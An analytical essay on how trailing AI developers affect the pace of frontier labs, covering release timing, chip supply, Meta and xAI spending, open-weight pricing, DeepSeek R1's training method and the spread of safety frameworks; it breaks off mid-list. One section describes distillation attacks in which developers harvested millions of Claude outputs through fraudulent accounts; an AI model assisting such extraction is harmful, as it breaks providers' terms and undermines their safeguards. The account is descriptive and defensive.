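Suppose a leader finishes a new model every six months and releases each one two months later. A follower's launch then prompts it to cut the wait to one month. The next release comes five months after the last, which looks like acceleration to customers. After that, releases are six months apart again because the leader is still finishing models at the same speed. It can gain only one more month this way, by releasing models as soon as they are finished.

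GPT-5.2 fits this pattern, since OpenAI already had the model and could release it at most a few weeks earlier. Small updates and price cuts, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, advance the frontier even less.

Hurrying can take effort away from research. During its code red, OpenAI postponed work on advertising and AI agents to improve ChatGPT, and The Verge reported that it would focus on the chatbot's speed, reliability and customisability. Postponing advertising doesn't slow frontier progress, but postponing agents might, if OpenAI would have learned from that work how to make models better at long tasks.

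An earlier release can nevertheless speed up later development, most simply by bringing in more revenue to pay for chips and staff. A model that goes on sale three weeks early earns revenue for three more weeks, unless its successor also arrives three weeks early. The extra time is useful when customers on a service like Vercel's move to new models within a month.

Users also find problems that a company's own testers miss. Kavukcuoglu told Albergotti that nothing could replace "hundreds of millions of users testing something in many different ways". Google said it had used feedback on Argon to improve Carbon, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. But Carbon came out only 15 days after Argon's general release, so most of that feedback probably came from earlier testers or affected only the last stage of training. A company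 can also use a model in its own research without releasing it publicly, as Google's staff did with Argon.

Rivals also gain from an early release. They can test the new model, pay to use it in their own work and copy what they can, and DeepSeek went further by publishing how it had trained R1. The release may also change rivals' plans for years. Albergotti describes Google as racing to build what became Gemini after ChatGPT's surprising success, and three years later Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI. Gemini was a new line of research, unlike Bard, which put an old model in a new product. Gemini 3 could have brought GPT-5.2 forward by 20 days, and ChatGPT may have brought Gemini forward by much more. Both OpenAI in 2022 and Google in 2025 were at or near the front, so a developer five months behind should not expect to have the same effect.

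## What weaker developers do to money, chips, staff and ideas

A developer five months behind may never make a leader change a release date, but it still buys chips, hires researchers and sells cheap models. These activities can speed up or slow down the leaders even if they ignore the weaker developer.

A weaker developer can both add some resources to the industry and take others from the leaders. If it funds its research with profits from another business, it adds money to the field, but it may also buy chips that the leaders would otherwise have bought.

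### Why more money can mean slower leaders

Suppose the leaders spend $80 billion a year on chips and buy the entire supply, and then a follower starts spending another $20 billion a year. If chipmakers can't make more, the price rises and the leaders get fewer chips for the same money. The table sets the leaders' chips and research speed at 100 before the follower arrives. It assumes that the leaders' budgets don't change and, as in Gan's model, that halving a lab's chips cuts its research speed by about 30 percent.

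| Situation | Total spending | Total chips | Leaders' chips | Leaders' speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follower | $80bn | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New money, fixed chip supply | $100bn | 100 | 80 | 89 |
| New money, supply rises 1% for each 1% rise in price | $100bn | 112 | 89 | 94 |
| New money, supply meets all demand at the old price | $100bn | 125 | 100 | 100 |
| Money taken from the leaders' investors, fixed supply | $80bn | 100 | 75 | 86 |

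In the second row, total spending rises by a quarter, but the leaders slow down by 11 percent. Someone who judged the pace by spending would conclude that the race had sped up.

In the short run, the AI industry seems closest to the fixed-supply rows. In its share prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns that most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan and that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are at an early stage. Anthropic normally books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In the third quarter of 2026, customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. It was short of chips rather than money, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the time.

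Over several years, high prices should draw in more supply, bringing the industry closer to the conditions in the fourth row of the table. A follower's orders then help to pay for factories and data centres that the leaders may later use. The same follower could therefore slow the leaders this year and speed them up three years later.

Experienced researchers are scarce too, and training more of them takes years. But researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, so a follower that hires from a leader may both slow the leader and reduce its own lag.

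### Meta's attempt to catch up

Meta's 2025 models were poorly received in Silicon Valley, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded by rebuilding the company's AI unit under Alexandr Wang. Meta hired Wang in June 2025 while investing about $14 billion in Scale AI, the data company he ran.

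Meta then tried to hire staff from the leading developers. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received such offers, and that Altman was making counter-offers. Later that month, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff in a leaked memo that the company was "recalibrating" pay. Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, left OpenAI anyway and became chief scientist of Meta's new lab.

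This is fairly direct evidence that a follower changed what a leader paid its staff, but much weaker evidence that the leader's research slowed. Even a $100 million bonus is small next to the cost of computing, since it equals about one day of the rent that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for data-centre capacity. Losing a few people who knew how to run the largest training projects could matter more than raising pay for those who stayed, but outsiders can't measure that. Competition for staff has not stopped the leaders from growing. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, to roughly 5,300.

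Meta spends far more on equipment than on recruits. Meta (2026) reported capital expenditure of $34.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) describes this as nearly double the figure a year earlier. Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion for the full year. Its operations generated $32.8 billion in cash that quarter, $2.1 billion less than its capital expenditure. Its headcount was 15 percent lower than a year before. In October it announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it plans to use to raise money, pay staff and make acquisitions.

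Nearly all of Meta's money comes from advertising, so Meta is adding money to the field rather than diverting investment from the leaders. But it still has to buy chips from much the same supply chain as they do. Anthropic complains in its prospectus of competing for computing power with "some of the world's largest and most well-capitalized technology companies", a description that fits Meta.

The spending has narrowed Meta's gap. Its best model in August was about six months behind when it came out. In October it launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its "first frontier model" and which Meta's leadership claimed matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at coding and at financial and legal questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it was almost certainly no match for Claude Opus 5.5. He inferred this from the lack of people loudly saying that it was, which is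 reasonable but weaker evidence than a test.

Meta also uses its chips for much besides research. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used its Muse agent in its first six weeks, and The Business Times reports that the agent needs so much computing power that Meta has not yet launched it worldwide. The leading developers can't use those chips, whether Meta uses them to train models or to run the agent.

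Meta more likely influences Anthropic through the price and availability of chips than by prompting it to invest more to keep up. Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, and the timing fits a response to Meta. But Anthropic attributes its shortage of capacity to customer demand, and its prospectus names Google and OpenAI, not Meta, as its main competitors among frontier developers. If Anthropic is spending to keep up with anyone, it is probably one of those two.

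### How xAI's data centres came to serve Claude

Elon Musk's company xAI also spent heavily to catch up, but Anthropic, one of the leaders, now uses a large part of what xAI built. The terms of the arrangement are in securities filings by Anthropic and by SpaceX, which is now xAI's parent company.

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced a deal with SpaceX to use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The companies soon extended the deal to part of the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). A revised prospectus, quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*, put the total at about 325,000 chips.

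The deal has since grown much larger. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, puts it at up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That would be $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter was $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

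SpaceX originally built the data centres for xAI. IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* reports that Musk said his company didn't need all the capacity. In its prospectus, SpaceX described the deal with Anthropic as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". It moved its own training to Colossus 2, where it was working on Grok 5.

A follower's computing capacity can end up with a leader because the follower orders too many chips and the leader orders too few. The follower orders a year or more ahead, hoping its models will attract customers, while the leader underestimates its own growth. When the chips arrive, an hour of computing earns more from Claude's customers than from Grok's, so Anthropic can offer more for it than SpaceX could make by using it. Few owners would leave chips idle at current prices. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*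 reports that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year.

Anthropic said it would use the chips mainly for inference, or running finished models for customers. It doubled the five-hour usage limits in Claude Code, its programming tool, and raised other limits. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* notes that some users had been moving to OpenAI's rival tool. Without SpaceX's chips, Anthropic would have had to turn customers away or take chips from research. The deal could therefore speed up its research even if its researchers never used Colossus.

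xAI's effect depends on what would have happened without it. If nobody else would have built the data centres, xAI added capacity that benefited a leader, Anthropic. If the leaders would have bought the same chips, xAI only made Anthropic pay a middleman. The truth is probably in between. Anthropic could have ordered more chips in 2025, but it didn't foresee the demand, and xAI took the risk of buying them early.

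In patent-race models, a stronger follower puts more pressure on the leader, but a weak follower can also help the leader by renting it chips. The less successful Grok is, the more chips SpaceX has to spare for Claude. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it could take the capacity back for its own projects. Neither company can cancel one part of the deal before January 2027 or the other part before March 2027, but after that either can leave with 90 days' notice. If Grok suddenly became popular, Anthropic could lose much of its capacity within months, and it normally books replacement capacity a year or more ahead.

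The rent Anthropic pays SpaceX for compute also funds a competitor's research. The original fee was $15 billion a year, while SpaceX's AI business lost a little over $6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

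Anthropic depends on other competitors in the same way. It has committed about $121 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, both of which also develop models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could favour their own models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

### What cheap open-weight models do to research budgets

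A follower that sells a good model cheaply or gives it away can reduce what the leaders earn, and so what they can spend on research. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80 percent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5.

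Open models can now also do work that people pay for. Cloutier and colleagues judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By August, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one customer company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

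Anthropic's accounts don't yet show that kind of damage. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Growth slowed from 145 percent to 47 percent, but Mowshowitz blames mainly unpopular Claude models and a strong model from OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore have lost more to another leading developer than to the open models.

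Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on the expensive short-term capacity. The third-quarter result also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Data from Vercel's routing service help explain how open models can spread so fast without shrinking Anthropic's revenue. Open models processed more than half of the text on Vercel in August, up from 13 percent in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money. Customers were paying Anthropic at least roughly twice as much per unit of text as they paid for open models. They may be using open models for simple, high-volume work and Claude for difficult tasks. Some of the open models' work may also be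 new rather than taken from Anthropic.

Falling prices don't necessarily reduce revenue either. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argued that total spending on AI would hold up even after a 90 percent price cut, as long as usage kept growing at its current rate. But extra usage requires extra chips. After a 20 percent price cut, a lab must sell 25 percent more to earn the same revenue. In Gan's model, a lab gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers and 50 percent to capability research. If that lab serves the extra usage with chips from research, the research share falls to about 39 percent and research slows by about 12 percent.

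Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that in some weeks Anthropic made its models about 20 percent more efficient to run. One such software improvement would cancel most or all of the effect of the price cut.

A leader could also keep its price and accept losing customers. It would still have its chips, because it has already committed to pay for them. Anthropic, for example, owes at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of how its business does. In the short run, the leader would have more chips for research because fewer would be serving customers. A year or more later, lower revenue would mean smaller orders for new chips. Price pressure from a follower could therefore speed up a leader's research at first and slow it down afterwards.

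**Price pressure may make leaders develop new models faster.** A leader can escape cheap competition by releasing something that the cheap models can't match. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, so its revenue depends on frequent releases. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research.

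To see when this argument works, suppose a leader's current model earns $2 billion a month after running costs, and a better model would earn $3 billion. With no cheap rival, the better model adds $1 billion a month, or $6 billion in total if the leader replaces it after six months.

Now suppose the current model's earnings fall to $0.5 billion a month because an open model matches it. The better model would then add $2.5 billion a month until an open model matched it too.

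| Time until an open model matches the better one | What the better model adds |
|---|---|
| No cheap rival | $6 billion |
| 4 months | $10 billion |
| 2.4 months | $6 billion |
| 2 months | $5 billion |

A follower four months behind, which is close to recent estimates for open models, gives the leader more reason to build the better model than it would have with no follower. If the lag fell below about two and a half months, the leader would have less reason to build it than with no follower. In every case with a cheap rival, the leader also takes in $1.5 billion a month less while it builds the model.

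The lower income limits the leader's spending only if it can't get money elsewhere. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had almost $132 billion of it. Its stock-market listing in November brought in about $81 billion more. So for now, cheap open models probably do more to hurry Anthropic than to limit its spending. That could change if investors lost confidence. In August, shareholders had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, but slower growth lowered expectations to about $1.3 trillion.

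In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that a model's strength explained 80 to 90 percent of how much it mattered as a competitor, and that whether its weights were open was mostly a "red herring". He has a commercial interest in that view, but it fits the evidence from 2026, when open models seriously threatened the leaders' prices only after they were good enough for paid work.

### What followers copy from leaders

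*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, then reward the attempts that get good grades. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks that competitor's terms of service.

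In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |

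Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and reported that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start copying a model within a day of its release, though it still has to train on the data it collects.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copies improved. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, so 150,000 exchanges is not a huge amount, although a small, well-chosen set can be valuable. Anthropic also has an interest here, because it uses distillation to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But Anthropic isn't the only company to complain. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

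Distillation alone can't push the frontier forward, since it needs a better model to copy. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open-weight models, Amodei wrote that it can bring Chinese models "to within a few months" of American ones but can't make them equal or superior. Distillation affects the pace through the leader's incentives. If it cut the lag in the example above from four months to two, the value of the leader's next model would fall by half. But a follower that depends on copying leaves the leader more room to slow down, as in Gan's catch-up formula.

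Leaders put resources into defending against distillation. Anthropic has built systems to detect it and has tightened its checks on some kinds of account. Some companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be especially useful for training a copy. According to TNW (2026), Amodei has acknowledged that developers can often identify the accounts responsible only after a lot of copying has happened. Copiers pay for access, so distillation also brings the leader some revenue, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much.

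### What leaders can learn from followers

Ideas can also travel from a follower to the leaders, most easily when the follower publishes them. DeepSeek did so with R1 in January 2025. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how it trained a model to reason by trial and error:

1. DeepSeek took a model that it had trained to predict text and gave it mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check.
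2. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. A simple program rewarded the correct ones, and also rewarded answers in the right format.
3. DeepSeek compared each answer with the rest of its group, using the formula: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It then adjusted the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and repeated the process many times.

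Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem because no answer scored better than the others. Older methods used a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be. Comparing answers within a group saves computing power by removing the need for that network.

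With this method alone, a first version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition. DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand worked examples to make its reasoning readable, then added further rounds.

Other developers began using the method within weeks. DeepSeek had released the model's weights but not its training data or full code, so the AI company Hugging Face began a public project to rebuild the missing parts. A group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle for about $30. When researchers at ByteDance tried the method on a larger model, they found the published description incomplete. Their first attempt scored 30 on the mathematics competition, against 47 for DeepSeek's version. They then changed the method, reached 50 with half as many training steps, and published their code and data.

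The clearest effect of publishing R1's method was to help other followers catch up with something OpenAI already had. Most of the developers known to have used the method were other followers and academics. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, four months before R1, and Mark Chen said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The leaders may still have learned something about building reasoning models cheaply, and Amodei acknowledged that DeepSeek's work contained "some important innovations". Because the leaders rarely publish their training methods, outsiders can't tell how much of DeepSeek's work they used.

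Investors initially expected R1 to reduce spending on chips. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, because R1 seemed so cheap to train that it suggested developers had been buying more chips than they needed. Amodei argued that this was a misunderstanding. He told ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality had already been falling by about three-quarters a year, and that R1 was roughly on that trend. He expected developers to use the savings to train better models and to spend more in total. By autumn 2026 they were spending far more, as Meta's and Anthropic's figures show, though growing customer demand would probably have led them to do so without R1.

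## What a cautious developer does to the pace from the front and from behind

Safety practices can spread between developers just as training methods do. A developer that accepts delays or lost sales for the sake of safety may therefore slow its rivals by example, even while competition from its products pushes them to hurry. Anthropic is the best case because it has openly tried to set such an example without making rivals hurry, and because it has been both a small follower and the leader.

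### Anthropic's founding and the model it held back

In late 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned with six senior colleagues. They founded Anthropic early the next year, and seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile. Amodei said the split was about trust and shared values. *To Vima* reports that quarrels over power and credit also played a part.

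Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. Some dangers may appear only in models with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need access to such models. Anthropic acknowledged that its research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave it studying models far behind the frontier. It said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on that document, objected that it didn't discuss the incentives pushing the company to accelerate, or why other labs would pay attention to the company's safety work.

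Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and the best public models. Amodei has since given a more strategic reason, telling Perrigo, and repeating on a podcast in February 2026, that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race. The 2023 document doesn't mention a race when it describes the decision, but it presents the decision as an example of care in demonstrating frontier capabilities, so the two accounts are compatible.

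### Whether the delay slowed anyone

On the podcast, Amodei estimated that the delay "probably" gained the world a few months, and said that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it (NDTV). But other companies knew about the model. According to a Reuters investigation in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Sam Altman, who told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible. One person remembered the instruction as "We got to ship this in two weeks." OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

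The effect of the delay therefore depends on the comparison. The dates in the first and last rows are estimates.

| World | Start of the chatbot boom | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude in summer 2022 | Around the end of August 2022 | 3 months earlier |
| Anthropic holds Claude back, and OpenAI hears of it | 30 November 2022 | – |
| OpenAI hears of no rival chatbot | Mid-March 2023 | 3½ months later |

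Holding Claude back may have slowed the race by about three months compared with releasing it at once. But building Claude may have sped the race up by slightly more than that compared with having no chatbot for OpenAI to hear about. Amodei's "few months" uses the first comparison, while a critic who asks how Anthropic's existence affected the race would use the second.

Both figures are upper limits. A startup of about 50 people might not have set off a boom in 2022 as OpenAI did. OpenAI had only considered a March launch, and one of its co-founders was already working separately on a chat interface, so ChatGPT might have come out before March anyway. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and helped build the product sooner.

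Even so, this is the strongest evidence on record that a smaller AI developer hurried a larger one. OpenAI changed its plans because of a model that the public couldn't use. The immediate effect was an earlier release, but ChatGPT then alarmed Google and drew a lot of money into the field, so the episode probably sped up research too. Anthropic trailed OpenAI in staff, money and products, but by much less in model quality, so the episode is poor evidence about a developer whose models are five months behind.

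Anthropic's restraint could not reassure OpenAI, because OpenAI had apparently heard about the chatbot and had no promise that Anthropic would keep waiting. A developer that keeps its restraint secret while its progress becomes known puts pressure on its rivals without giving them an example to follow.

### The case for being at the front

Amodei's name for the example that Anthropic hopes to set is the "race to the top". In his November 2026 essay, Amodei stresses that this doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. It means showing that responsible practices are possible, then using the pressures of the market to make rivals adopt them. He describes how this works in recruitment:

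1. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice and becomes known for it.
2. A candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic partly for that reason.
3. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down.
4. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

A leader attracts more of the candidates its rivals want, so this should work better from the front. Amodei says that it still works from behind, but less strongly. The evidence for the mechanism is his own account, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so other companies may get an exaggerated idea of what recruits care about.

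Customers can reward caution as well. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within a day, Americans were uninstalling ChatGPT at three times the usual rate, and Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store, according to Spider's Web's *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach. Czy Dario Amodei uratuje wizerunek Doliny Krzemowej?* (2026). But Anthropic's refusal didn't lead its main rival to refuse too, as OpenAI had signed the contract that Anthropic turned down.

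Anthropic had more success with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. On 7 April 2026 it published a 244-page report on the model and announced that only selected partners could use it, to give defenders a head start (University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*). OpenAI soon adopted a similar arrangement for its own cybersecurity model, despite Altman's initial mockery. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, a long time when most leads last only weeks. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei later cited this delay to defend his strategy.

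The same announcement also put pressure on OpenAI. That week OpenAI told investors in a note that its rapid expansion of computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had heard only about Anthropic's progress in 2022, but in 2026 it also learned of the restraint and reacted to both.

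Being at the front may also help with legislation, since lawmakers can more easily require what a leading company already does. Amodei makes this argument for the proposals in his November essay, several of which Anthropic had begun to follow voluntarily.

The 2024 forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* offers another defence of a strong Anthropic, one that doesn't depend on the company being cautious. It argues that a company with the only first-rate model can charge high prices, which attracts investors. If several companies have similar models, investors can't tell who will win and expect lower profits from all of them. They might then give OpenAI and Anthropic each a third of what they would have given OpenAI alone. By Gan's rule for chips and research speed, a lab with a third of the chips would move 43 percent more slowly.

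But this assumes that competition doesn't attract more money. If total investment tripled, OpenAI would return to its original speed and also have a rival. Events since 2024 look more like this second case. Semafor reported that by May 2026 Anthropic had completed a $30 billion funding round and overtaken OpenAI in valuation. Meanwhile, OpenAI was using its rivalry with Anthropic to justify its own spending on computing.

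### The case against another strong competitor

The argument over Anthropic's effect on the race became heated in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3. The largest version, Opus, overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Willison (2024) pointed out that other companies had taken a year to catch up with GPT-4.

Many people concerned about AI safety had understood that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had the impression that it was committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". In the replies to *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an Anthropic employee insists that staff had only shared general thoughts about strategy, which listeners mistook for a promise. Others answer that Anthropic benefited from the belief and did little to correct it. If people funded or joined Anthropic because of a commitment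 that didn't exist, that matters for how much to trust its later promises.

Whether Claude 3 sped anyone up is a separate question. Its technical advance was small, since a newer version of GPT-4 still scored higher on the benchmarks used to test both. Some people in the debate also asked how OpenAI could release its next model three months early. It could not cut much from training, because it needed a better model than Claude 3, so it would have to save time on product work or safety testing. On that reasoning, pressure from Anthropic was more likely to reduce safety work than to bring the next level of capability forward.

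Anthropic's influence on OpenAI's development work became clearer after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025. Daily Sabah reports that OpenAI then focused more on business software and moved resources into Codex, its own coding tool. This shift probably affected the pace more than an early release would, because better coding models also help companies do AI research. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would still have had good commercial reasons to improve Codex, but perhaps less urgent ones. OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's success with them.

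Some critics trace the problem back further and describe Anthropic's founders as moderate accelerationists, who sped up AI while believing they were making it safer. Several of the founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, and had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. The founders usually argue in their defence that somebody else would soon have done the same. The critics reply that neither Google nor Chinese companies committed very large sums to language models until ChatGPT had shown their appeal. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

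The critics are right that progress might have happened at different times without these researchers. But most of the work they object to took place at OpenAI before 2021, so it is evidence of how safety-minded researchers can affect the pace from inside a leading company. By the time these researchers founded Anthropic, OpenAI had published its results on scaling and GPT-3, and leaving could not undo that.

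A reputation for safety can also bring in people and money that would otherwise have stayed out of the race. Perrigo reports that some of Anthropic's earliest funding came from investors linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through his company FTX. Some of these investors might never have backed an ordinary AI company, and some researchers might have worked at a university or a charity if no developer had seemed responsible enough. But an engineer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic only moves between competitors. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. The reputation affects the pace in the same way whether or not it is deserved, though a deserved one also brings some safety work.

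Mowshowitz says that by competing at the front, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race both towards superintelligence and towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers those practices far from good enough, especially as Anthropic could still set an example from second place.

Second place is better than first for a cautious developer only if, as it falls behind, the pressure it puts on rivals fades faster than the influence of its example. If both fade at the same rate, the harm and the benefit shrink equally. In Vickers's tug-of-war model, the pressure fades very fast. The spread of safety frameworks offers a way to test whether a follower's example fades as quickly.

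### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a developer's public plan for handling dangerous abilities in its future models. It lists the abilities the developer will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets the level at which each becomes a serious concern. If a model reaches that level, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

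In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to make commitments of this kind. It published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Perrigo reports that Amodei hoped the policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding rules.

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
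| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |

The order fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the testing organisation that later became METR, with developing the general approach. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, so OpenAI could have learned about the approach from ARC Evals rather than from Anthropic.

Governments were also pressing developers to publish safety policies. The British government asked leading developers to do so before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks in time for a third summit in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta published its own just before the February deadline, so its timing is weak evidence about Anthropic's influence.

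If the summits would have produced frameworks by May 2024 without Anthropic's example, that example brought OpenAI's forward by five months at most, and Google DeepMind's by very little. But the summits might have achieved less without a working example, because it is much easier to ask 16 companies for a document when a competitor has already published one.

Anthropic was a follower when this happened, since GPT-4 remained the best model until early 2024. ARC Evals had no frontier model. This supports Mowshowitz's view that a developer does not have to lead to set an example, at least when the practice is easy to adopt. Publishing a framework requires little change from a developer until a model reaches one of the framework's limits. Persuading rivals to match a four-month delay is much harder, and a distant follower may have no influence on their decision.

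CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studies such promises as "costly signals", which are believable because breaking them would hurt the sender. A framework is an example of what CSET calls tying hands, since the company would be embarrassed to abandon a public commitment. That embarrassment may not be enough to hold a company to its word. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned in Perrigo's article that the profit motive could easily override these policies, and Anthropic has since amended a central commitment in its own policy.

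In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra for two weeks because its framework required it, which is the clearest sign that a framework can affect the pace. If OpenAI would have had no framework without Anthropic, and would not have paused without a framework, Anthropic's example slowed part of OpenAI's work by two weeks. The true effect is probably smaller, because OpenAI would have had other reasons to secure a model that was so good at hacking. Rumours about Claude may have brought ChatGPT's launch forward by up to three and a half months, but the two figures can't be subtracted because one measures a pause in development and the other an earlier launch.

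### Whether caution leaves a more reckless developer in front

So far, the cautious developer has kept its position. But caution may cost so much that the developer falls behind, leaving a less careful one to lead. People who favour regulation over voluntary standards sometimes make this argument, which rests on four premises:

1. Developers with more capable models improve them faster, because they attract more investment and get more help from their own AI.
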